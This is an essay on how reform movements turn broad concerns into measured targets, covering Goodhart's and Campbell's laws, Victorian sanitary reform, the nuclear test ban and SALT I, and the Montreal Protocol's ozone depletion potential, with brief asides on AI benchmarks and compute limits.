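# How reform movements narrow systemic concerns into measurable targets, and whether AI safety is doing the same

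## How a broad concern becomes a measured target

Most reform movements begin with a broad complaint, such as that cities are making people ill or that the arms race is out of hand, and many end up pursuing a number. Campaigners have organised around death rates, tonnes of carbon dioxide and indices of animal populations, and governments have written such numbers into laws and treaties. Sociologists, economists and historians have studied what happens when a number replaces a complaint, and they disagree about how much harm it does. AI safety may be going through the same change, as its early, general worries turn into legal limits and benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks for comparing AI models).

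An experiment in the schools of Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, is a small example of this change. The broad demand was for better teaching for children whom the ordinary system had failed. Around 1970 the schools hired private contractors, who used teaching machines and individualised lessons, and agreed to pay them according to how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. In a paper first published in 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) reported that the contractors taught the children the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous, although it was not obviously a wrong reading of the contract.

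A **systemic concern** is a worry about harm that arises from how the parts of a society, an ecosystem or a technology work together, and not from one part alone. Poor schooling is an example, since homes, budgets and teaching all affect it. A **proxy measure** is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people cannot measure directly, as a test score stands in for an education. A proxy becomes a **measured target** once somebody sets a level or a deadline for it and expects others to meet it. **Narrowing** is the replacement of a systemic concern by one or a few measured targets. The term is neutral, since a movement may narrow its concern knowingly and be right to do so.

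Narrowing usually requires people to put unlike things on one scale. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define **commensuration** as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. A test score does this to a child who reads well and a child who adds well; climate negotiators do it when they count methane in tonnes of carbon dioxide. A common scale lets people add the things up and trade one for another. Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a mode of power. Whoever sets the rate of exchange has already settled much of the argument about what matters. They also take seriously people's claims that something is incommensurable. A community that says no sum of money could stand for its river is refusing to trade it at any price.

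A movement can narrow its focus without going as far as **goal displacement**, in which an organisation comes to pursue its means or its indicators instead of its original aim. In 1966, the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash described the account that then dominated their field, which goes back to Max Weber and Robert Michels. In this account, a movement organisation gains an economic and social base, new leaders replace the charismatic founders, a bureaucracy develops, and the organisation accommodates itself to the society it had meant to change. Zald and Ash accepted that this happens but denied that it has to. Organisations can also split, form coalitions, disappear or become more radical, depending on internal and external pressures. Adopting a numerical target is therefore not enough to show goal displacement. That requires evidence that the organisation kept pursuing the target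 even where doing so no longer served its original aim.

### Why movements narrow

The most immediate reason to adopt a measured target is that it helps people within a movement agree. People who share a complaint often disagree about its causes and even more about the cure, and a broad programme forces them to have that argument before they can act. They can each support a single target for their own reasons. In a case like Texarkana's, an employer who wants literate workers and a parent who wants a happier child can both vote for higher reading scores without resolving their disagreement about what a school is for.

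Law also pushes broad concerns toward measurable targets, because a court can apply a fixed line much more easily than a concern. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) asks the reader to imagine a tax system that invited citizens to contribute their fair share. They would dwell on their hardships and on the good they had already done in other ways. Wise officials might set each person's bill more justly than any code could, but their judgements would vary from place to place and the public would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Tax systems therefore use fixed rules, accountants look for gaps in them, and further rules fill the gaps.

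Porter argues more broadly that reliance on numbers grows out of distrust. Trusted professions keep their discretion, while those vulnerable to outside pressure have to give it up and follow rules. He therefore thinks the usual account, in which confident experts impose calculation on everyone else, mostly gets the direction wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, prominent American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on professional interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would lose confidence, and the regulators largely won.

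His best case is cost-benefit analysis. Engineers, not economists, developed it under political attack at the US Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that built much of the country's flood defences. The idea that a public work should be worth more than it costs was old and vague. A 1936 flood control act made it measurable by requiring the Corps to find a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one before any flood-control project could go ahead. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked public dams and canals, then sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the agency to rely on its own judgement.

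Disputes between rival agencies did more damage, as on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned a large dam there to the Corps if its benefits were mainly flood control, and to the Bureau of Reclamation if they were mainly irrigation. The two agencies counted benefits differently and reached different answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Only uniform methods seemed likely to prevent another one. Such methods give officials authority to decide because they make officials appear to have no discretion, which Porter describes as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence."

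A reform campaign that asks a distrusted agency to use better judgement will persuade few of the agency's critics. If it asks for a ratio or a ceiling instead, those critics can check whether the agency meets it. Porter's evidence is mainly American, and he thinks the United States has encouraged distrust of personal judgement more than most places, so the pull towards numbers may well be weaker where people defer more to officials.

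Opponents can also benefit from a narrow demand, as the Corps's enemies did. The power companies could dispute the figures without having to argue that floods were good. An industry that would fight a general attack on its practices to the end may settle for a limit on one pollutant, because the limit leaves the rest of its business alone. A movement therefore has reason to accept such an offer, but also to examine it carefully.

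Funding also encourages movements to adopt measured targets. Campbell observed that governments tend to give special programmes too little money and the problems that established institutions have already failed to solve. Advocates must overcome a great deal of inertia to get such a programme started, so they promise too much. Even a good programme then falls short of those promises, and everyone involved comes to fear evaluation. Campbell called this the "overadvocacy trap". He wanted advocates to argue from the seriousness of the problem and to say openly that the first remedy might fail. Critics replied that this was a failure of leadership, since nobody changes an institution without firm conviction, and Campbell admitted that he had no full answer. A measured target offers advocates and funders an obvious way out of the trap, because it can show change before the next budget, which a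 systemic concern rarely does.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about measured targets came out of monetary policy. Britain adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, described running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person encyclopedia entry, sets out the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to steer the quantity of money instead. There are several ways to count money, and each country chose the one that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. An oil shock and a property bust would explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck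 that it seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed a law: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He meant it as a humorous aside and said it rested on limited empirical observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern recast it in the broader and much more absolute form that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

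*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the original law with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April probably predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would fail. This would happen without anyone cheating, because the link between rings and births depended on habits that couples had no reason to keep under the policy.

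Campbell reached a similar idea by studying social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably has the better claim to having had it first. He stated two laws, which he called pessimistic. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

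His police example shows both effects. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. They could also strike bargains with burglars, which undermined justice. A man caught in the act received a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and the researcher who studied this believed that some of these confessions were false.

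The body count in Vietnam began as a reform. Early estimates of enemy casualties were wildly inflated, so officials replaced them with a deliberately cautious figure, the number of bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then started to rate battalions by it. Having bodies to count became a military goal in its own right, alongside or in place of holding territory, and Campbell argued that this pressure led to the massacre of civilians at My Lai. He conceded that his evidence as a whole was mostly anecdotal, but the general pattern recurs in very different settings. He cited Soviet factories that made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set them by number.

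Goodhart's and Campbell's laws overlap and are often treated as one, but they describe different problems. Goodhart's law concerns the link between a quantity that officials can steer and one that they care about, which can break even when every figure is accurate. Campbell's law concerns people with something at stake, who may falsify a figure, change their work to suit it, or both. Campbell also held that the more heavily a figure is used, the greater the corruption. In Chicago, he observed, people trusted census returns more than vote counts, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because until recently little had depended on the census.

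Neither law shows that targets are a mistake. Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart, who worked at a central bank, could hardly have opposed all targets, and that no one can run a large organisation without figures that trigger action when they move out of range. Davies reads Goodhart's law as applying to proxies for the hidden state of a complex system. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can count infections and know whether they are succeeding, however complicated the setting. Davies therefore recommends targeting the thing one cares about rather than something thought to be related to it.

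This argument is persuasive about smallpox but helps less with a systemic concern, which may have no single central quantity to target. It also doesn't resolve Campbell's concern, because the officials he described could corrupt a direct count as easily as a proxy. According to the studies Campbell relied on, the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was that police left some crimes unrecorded and classed others as less serious. Davies grants that gaming is a more general problem than the one Goodhart described. Campbell suggested using outside evaluators, watchdogs such as the teachers' union that played this part in a later experiment in Seattle, and several imperfect indicators instead of one, although he knew that not everyone expected multiple indicators to work.

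### When narrowing pays

Whether a target does more good than harm depends on what happens to the work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this formally in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder and also directs the worker's attention toward those tasks. The paper's running example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or clear thinking.

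With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best rate of reward for the measured one rises and falls with the quantity

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task grows more costly as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should pay less for test scores than it would based on their value alone. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay more.

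When effort on a measured task takes the same amount away from an indispensable task that isn't measured, it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time. A builder offered such a bonus would neglect courtesy and care, which the homeowner cannot write into a contract. A fixed fee works better if, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

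An example, which is not from their article, shows how much the outcome depends on the relation between the tasks. Suppose a movement divides ten units of effort between a measured task, m, and an unmeasured task, u, and the value of the result is √m + √u, so that each further unit spent on a task adds less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. If a funder rewards only m and the movement puts all ten units there, the measured part rises from 2.24 to 3.16. That 41% gain would look like success in an annual report, but total value falls from 4.47 to 3.16.

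Changing one assumption reverses this decision. If each unit of work on m also counts as 0.8 units of work on u, as a campaign for clean water might also improve housing, value becomes √m + √(u + 0.8m).

| Division of ten units | Measured part | Total value, no spillover | Total value, spillover of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on m, five on u | 2.24 | 4.47 | 5.24 |
| All ten on m | 3.16 | 3.16 | 5.99 |

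The measured part is identical in both worlds. Nobody who looked only at the target could tell which of them they were in. With a spillover of about a quarter, full concentration on m roughly ties with the even split, and putting some three-quarters of the effort on m beats both. (The example places the link between the tasks in the value of the work, where Holmstrom and Milgrom place it in the worker's costs, but the moral is much the same.)

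Their article also suggests that an employer who can divide the work should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A movement could try something similar, with one organisation pursuing the measured target while another, on steadier funding, works on what the target leaves out. However, the model assumes that the employer knows what the unmeasured work is worth, whereas movements generally have to guess and often disagree about it.

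### Four questions

The size of the spillover has to be determined from the evidence in each case. The same four questions help to do this for a Victorian sewer scheme and for a test of a language model.

- **What was the concern?** The answer has to come from what people said before the number existed, because they tend to describe the original aim differently afterwards.
- **What did they measure?** It matters how close the quantity lay to the concern, and who chose it.
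- **What moved?** The figure may have improved alone, or the condition behind it may have improved too, and some of the change might have come without any target.
- **What did the measure leave out?** Some of what it left out may have improved anyway through spillover, and other people may have taken up the rest. This is usually the hardest of the four to answer, since few people keep figures on the things they decided not to count.

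## Sanitation and nuclear disarmament, 1838 to 1979

British sanitary reform began in the Poor Law Commission, which supervised poor relief. Under the Poor Law of 1834, people who wanted relief had to enter a workhouse, which the authorities kept as unpleasant as possible. In 1838 the commission published two reports by doctors on fever among London's workers. According to *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* (Bastos, 2024), both reports blamed miasmas, the harmful gases that people then believed rose from rotting matter. One report listed remedies, including lined sewers, plentiful water, wider roads, less crowding in cheap inns and the removal of slaughterhouses from busy areas.

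The concern behind these reports was much wider than sewers. Cholera had reached England in 1831 and struck hardest in working-class districts, during a period of rural riots and agitation for the vote. Everybody accepted that the poor were sicker than the rich, but doctors disagreed about whether the cause was poverty or filth, and the answer affected what the government would have to pay for.

### Destitution or drains

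William Pulteney Alison, professor of medicine at the University of Edinburgh, argued that destitution did more than anything else to spread epidemic fever. According to an admiring review of his *Observations on the Management of the Poor in Scotland* (1840), Scotland's reliance on private charity left many of the poor without enough food and clothing to stay healthy, and death rates were considerably higher in Edinburgh and Glasgow than in London. Alison wanted Scotland to adopt compulsory poor relief similar to England's.

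Edwin Chadwick, the commission's secretary, had a stake in the dispute. He had helped write the report that led to the 1834 law, and if poverty caused fever, a law designed to make relief unattractive was probably making people ill. His own inquiry, published in 1842 and now known as the *Sanitary Report*, sold more than a hundred thousand copies. In it he argued that poverty was not the cause, since epidemics had been as frequent and as fatal in times of high wages and abundant food as in any others. Disease became rarer where towns installed drains, cleaned the streets and improved ventilation, and he thought these measures could add at least 13 years to a labourer's life. He dismissed the medical controversy over what caused fever as a distraction from the practical means of preventing it.

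Chadwick's main statistical evidence was the average age at death. *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (Hanley, 2002) shows that because the national statistical office did not record deaths by social class, he pressed local officials to sort them by hand and offered to pay their expenses. The average was 17 for labourers in Manchester and 52 for the gentry of rural Rutland. Farm labourers in Rutland earned at most half as much as Manchester factory workers, yet their average age at death was twice as high and matched that of the Manchester gentry. Chadwick reasoned that if poverty were the main cause of death, the Rutland labourers should have died younger.

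Wages are an imperfect measure of poverty. Chadwick knew that rents were higher in Manchester, but nobody had an index for comparing the cost of living. William Farr, the leading official statistician, and others pointed out almost at once that the average age at death in a place depends on how many young people live there as well as on how dangerous it is.

Alison's figures had problems too. He claimed that two-thirds of fever patients were destitute, compared with less than a fifth of the population. If so, a destitute person was at least eight times as likely as anyone else to become a fever patient. But he was counting patients in hospitals and dispensaries, so he had no record of people who had fever at home. In 1842 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which included both Alison and Chadwick, reported that it could not trace the effect of destitution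 on disease in the Scottish towns. Alison replied that the effect could be judged only in epidemic years. Hanley treats the committee's finding as a partial vindication of Chadwick and credits him with a real test, because he compared the same class in different places as well as different classes in the same place.

### The rule of 23 deaths per 1,000

Six years later, Parliament wrote a death rate into the Public Health Act of 1848. According to the Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848*, a new national body, the General Board of Health, could send an inspector to hold a public inquiry in a town if at least a tenth of the people who paid the local poor rate, and no fewer than thirty of them, petitioned for one. It could also do so if the town had averaged more than 23 deaths a year per 1,000 inhabitants over at least seven years. In either case, the Board could order an inquiry "if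 and when they shall think fit" but did not have to. Many histories overstate the Act by saying that it imposed a local board of health wherever the death rate exceeded 23 per 1,000.

If the townspeople had petitioned for the inquiry, and no local improvement law or boundary change was involved, the government could then apply the Act by an order of the Queen in Council. If they had not petitioned, the General Board had to draw up a provisional order, which had no force until Parliament confirmed it. A high death rate therefore allowed central government to start proceedings against a town's wishes, but not to apply the Act there without Parliament's approval.

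The number was usable because deaths were already being counted. England and Wales had registered deaths nationally since 1837, and the registrars had no obvious reason to adjust their returns to suit either Chadwick or the ratepayers. A later *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London* (Wellcome Collection) includes the kind of table the rule required. The City of London Union, a poor-law district, had 56,844 inhabitants in 1841 and recorded 8,490 deaths in the seven years from 1838 to 1844. This was about 1,213 deaths a year, or 21 per 1,000, which is below the threshold, though the Act exempted the City anyway. Anyone with the returns could do this calculation, whereas people would have disagreed about how filthy a town was.

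The threshold was also set at a sensible level. The death rate for England and Wales was about 22 per 1,000 in the 1840s, so the rule picked out towns with above-average mortality. In 1858, the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St. Martin-in-the-Fields* (Wellcome Library), which covered a central London parish, put the death rate at 17 per 1,000 in healthy districts and 30 in some of the worst parts of London.

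The crude death rate nevertheless shared a flaw with Chadwick's average age at death, because both depended on a town's share of children as well as its health. Suppose two towns each lose 50 of every 1,000 children a year, at an average age of two, and 15 of every 1,000 adults, at an average age of sixty. The towns are equally healthy, but the one with the larger share of children will have a higher crude death rate and a lower average age at death.

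| Per 1,000 inhabitants | Deaths a year | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|
| 200 children, 800 adults | 22 | 34 |
| 400 children, 600 adults | 29 | 20 |

Only the town with more children could have received an inspector. Health officers understood that death rates could mislead in this way. The Wellcome Collection's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Hackney* warned readers not to assume that the districts with the highest death rates were the least healthy or the worst run, because age, wealth, employment and crowding all affected the rate.

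That warning also shows that the death rate covered more than the policy attached to it, since it included deaths from hunger as well as from bad water. The Act narrowed the concern by directing the inspector to inquire into sewers, drainage, water supply, burial grounds and the sanitary condition of the inhabitants. It did not mention wages, food or poor relief, so an inspector could recommend drains even where people were dying of destitution.

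### What public health lost, and whether clean water made up for it

The historian Christopher Hamlin makes the fullest case that this was a loss in *Public Health and Social Justice in the Age of Chadwick* (1998). According to Anne Hardy's enthusiastic review, *Edwin Chadwick Revisited*, the book argues that Chadwick took up sanitation to draw attention away from the failures of the Poor Law and from poverty as a cause of disease, then kept at it to save his career. In this account, he selected cases, suppressed opinions he did not share and manipulated statistics. As a result, English public health came to deal with water and sewers instead of poverty, while sickness benefits and infant welfare came under other names, such as "preventive medicine" or "welfare". The 1842 inquiry focused mainly on working men, and women, children and the old were expected to benefit indirectly.

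Chadwick's own remedy also narrowed. By the mid-1840s he was recommending a single, inseparable system of constant water supply, house drains, pipe sewers and the profitable recycling of sewage. He told town councils that had been improving their streets for years that they had wasted their ratepayers' money. They resisted, and so did many engineers, who had to design what their clients could afford. According to Bastos, the General Board could not force a town to set up a local board and constantly complained that it lacked money and staff. In London, new sewers discharged straight into the Thames and made cholera worse. Chadwick lost his post in 1854. The death rate in England and Wales stayed at about 22 per 1,000 through the 1850s and 1860s, and began a clear decline only in the 1870s.

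Chadwick may have been right about water, whatever his motives. The best-known modern evidence comes from the United States, where in the late nineteenth century mortality was 30% higher in cities than in the countryside, and infant mortality was 140% higher, according to the Population Reference Bureau. In *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005), the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller compared mortality before and after 13 large cities began to filter or chlorinate their water. The cities made the change in different years, and Cutler and Miller used the differences in timing to separate the effect of clean water from that of other improvements. They attributed nearly half of the fall in total mortality to clean water, and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

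Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, repeated the analysis for 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, adding sewage treatment and bacteriological standards for milk. They found that filtration was associated with an 11–12% reduction in infant mortality. None of the other measures, including chlorination, appeared to have contributed. They also found transcription errors in the earlier study's data. Cutler and Miller (2022) acknowledged and corrected these errors in a published comment. Their corrected estimate for total mortality fell only from 43% to 38% of the decline, but their estimates for infants fell further. They attributed much of the remaining disagreement to uncertain population figures and to how each team coded years in which filtration began partway through.

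The two sets of percentages are easy to misread because the 2005 article reports shares of the decline in deaths, while the other set gives reductions in the death rate itself. If a city's infant deaths fell by 60%, and filtration cut them by 12%, filtration would account for about a fifth of the fall. That is well below the article's three-quarters, but still a great many children's lives. Both teams agree that filters saved lives. The benefits of sewage treatment and chlorination are much less certain.

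These studies support the reformers' choice of water more than their theory of disease. They concern American cities half a century after Chadwick, with filters that removed bacteria he knew nothing about. They do not test Alison's remedy, so they cannot show whether spending the same money on relief would have saved more lives. The poor did gain from clean water, which is the kind of spillover that makes a narrow target worthwhile. Some of what the sanitary programme left out developed elsewhere. Workhouses employed doctors and had infirmaries, and Bastos points out that they became an important route to public medical care over the following three decades. Hamlin's strongest point is that, for much of the century, a doctor who said low wages caused disease was no longer considered to be talking about public health. That would have been a loss even if all the sewers had worked.

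### From the bomb to strontium-90

The movement against nuclear weapons began with an even broader complaint. After 1945 its supporters wanted to abolish the bomb, and many also wanted international control of atomic energy or some form of world government. Governments easily ignored these demands. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its crew fell ill. Nuclear weapons were now harming people in peacetime, through fallout that anyone with the right instruments could measure.

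The most familiar measure became strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves chemically like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed through cows into milk, and settled in the bones and teeth of growing children, where it could remain for decades. From 1958, a group of scientists and other residents in St. Louis, Missouri, asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. Children born in 1963 had roughly fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

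Strontium-90 in milk was a poor proxy for the danger of nuclear war. It rose and fell with atmospheric testing and had no connection with how many weapons existed or how likely anyone was to use them. But it was very useful for a campaign, because parents could object to it without having an opinion about the Soviet Union, and governments could reduce it without giving up any weapons.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The three governments had spent years discussing a complete ban. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the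 Soviets offered two or three, so the negotiators settled for banning only the tests that could be monitored without inspections.

The treaty achieved what the fallout campaign had asked for. The three signatories stopped testing in the open air, although France and China, which had not signed, carried on until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Levels of strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth fell, but testing continued underground for almost thirty years.

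| Nuclear tests | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in air, space or water | 215 | 0 |
| United States, underground | about 130 | about 680 |
| Soviet Union, in air, space or water | 219 | 0 |
| Soviet Union, underground | 2 | about 490 |

The two countries together carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground testing programme to win his generals' and the Senate's support for the treaty. The weapons laboratories used the programme to develop, among other things, the small warheads that later allowed one missile to carry several.

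Public protest faded quickly. The historian Paul Boyer's 1984 article *From Activism to Apathy* described how the bomb almost disappeared from American political life after 1963. Boyer attributed this partly to the treaty, which eased public concern by making the danger seem smaller and by removing the fallout that had made it feel immediate. He also blamed the Vietnam War, which took up the same activists' energy, and the reassuring, highly technical language of deterrence theory. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement, agrees that it declined for several reasons, including exhaustion and Vietnam, but takes a more favorable view of what it achieved. He argues that public pressure did much to bring about the treaty and made leaders more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

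Both historians may be right. Without concern about strontium-90, the movement would probably not have won a treaty, and its broader demand had made little headway in the nine years before the *Lucky Dragon*. But campaigners had recruited many supporters through fear of contaminated milk, and once the milk was safer, they could not give those supporters an equally persuasive reason to stay involved. A mass movement against the weapons themselves did not return in the United States until about 1980.

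### Why SALT I counted launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over their nuclear arsenals in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In May 1972 they signed a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The State Department (1972) described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time". The agreement limited launchers, meaning the underground silos for intercontinental missiles and the missile tubes on submarines.

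The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based silos, frozen at | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |

Each country could add submarine tubes above its starting level only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The real ceilings were therefore 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, however each side divided them between land and sea. American negotiators could accept the lower total partly because the agreement did not limit warheads or bombers, and the United States was well ahead in bombers.

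Negotiators chose launchers because satellites could see them. Silos took many months to dig, and missile submarines came from a few known shipyards. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. The agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, made each side responsible for checking the other by "national technical means of verification", which in practice meant mainly satellites. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's checks. No inspector had to enter the Soviet Union, whose government would not have allowed it.

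The same text allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles, which let their arsenals grow. The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which release several warheads at separate targets, in 1970. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos, with three warheads each, and had fitted 496 submarine tubes with Poseidon missiles, which usually carried about ten. Together, these 1,046 launchers held some 6,600 warheads. Satellite images would have shown the same number of launchers if each missile had carried only one warhead.

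According to official American estimates, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and about 9,200 in 1979. The Soviet Union, which began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, went from about 2,500 to about 5,000. Both governments broadly kept to the launcher limits throughout.

The American programme to put several warheads on each missile dated from the 1960s and was justified mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Deployment started two years before the agreement limited launchers and would very likely have continued without it, so Goodhart's law is too simple an explanation for the growth in warheads. The limit did, however, make extra warheads the obvious way to expand a force that could no longer add silos. It also allowed both governments to present the arms race as under control while the number of warheads was rising fastest.

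Defenders of the agreement reply that a limit is of little use if nobody can check it, and that launchers were the only thing both sides could count. (For a similar reason, governments have since set limits on the computing power used to train AI models.) The Soviet Union had been adding silos rapidly, and it stopped. The agreement also established spying from space as a legitimate part of arms control, and every later treaty relied on this.

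This defence is good but incomplete. A missile with multiple warheads has to be tested in flight before anyone will trust it, and radar and ships can observe such tests from outside the country. A ban on flight tests in 1969 or 1970, before either side had mastered the technology, might therefore have been verifiable without inspectors. When the two governments discussed MIRVs in 1970, the Americans proposed a ban that included on-site inspection, which they had reason to expect the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban that would have allowed testing to continue, which would have let them catch up. Neither side seems to have tried very hard to reach an agreement. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the implications of a world with MIRVs.

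Verifying which missiles carried multiple warheads became much harder once the missiles were in their silos. A joint draft of the next treaty from November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, contains an article limiting missiles with multiple warheads, but the attached memorandum still lists their verification as unresolved. The negotiators eventually addressed this with a counting rule in SALT II, which the two leaders signed in June 1979 and the US Senate never approved. Every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads counted as carrying them, whatever was actually on board. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, extended this method in 1991 by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile and limiting the total to 6,000 on each side.

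By then the Soviet government had agreed to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could choose a missile, have its front section opened and count the objects inside. The treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads applied to the number that missiles actually carried. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and neither side had to count the warheads it kept in storage.

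## Ozone, greenhouse gases and the common unit of carbon, since 1974

Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped to start the baby-tooth survey in St. Louis, went on to criticise how American industry as a whole made things. *The Closing Circle* (1971) argues that since 1945 companies had replaced soap with detergent, wool with synthetic fibres and manure with nitrogen fertiliser because the new products were more profitable, and that each change left more waste in the water, soil or air. Rachel Carson had already attacked the indiscriminate use of pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned economic growth itself. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. They agreed that industry was damaging nature but disagreed about whether the remedy was fewer people,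 less consumption, different technology or public control of companies.

### Ozone depletion potential and the Montreal Protocol

The campaign to protect the ozone layer concerned a much smaller part of industry. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Companies were making roughly 800,000 tonnes of them a year and valued them because they reacted with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland pointed out that, for the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy them. The gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A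 single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way, and a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. Governments now wanted to limit several gases at once, and needed some way to compare them. They used the **ozone depletion potential**, which is a ratio to one of the commonest CFCs:

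ozone depletion potential of gas x = ozone destroyed by one tonne of x ÷ ozone destroyed by one tonne of CFC-11

CFC-11 therefore has a value of 1. The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, gave CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, a value of 0.8. It gave halon-1301, a gas in fire extinguishers, a value of 10. Each country multiplied its tonnes of each CFC by that CFC's value and added up the results. Industrialised countries had to halve their totals by the end of the 1990s.

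Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-113. Its weighted total was 1,000 + 800, or 1,800, and it had to reach 900. It could halve its use of both gases, or it could keep all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 to 100 tonnes. The second option would have suited a country like Japan, whose electronics factories depended on CFC-113 as a solvent. The Protocol restricted such exchanges by giving halons a separate total, so a country could not offset extra halons for fire extinguishers by cutting CFCs in spray cans.

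Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because the gases last for decades and chlorine would have kept building up. But the treaty also required governments to review its limits against the science at least every four years. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs the treaty, reports that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

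Every four years, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other agencies convene scientists who produce the official forecasts. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

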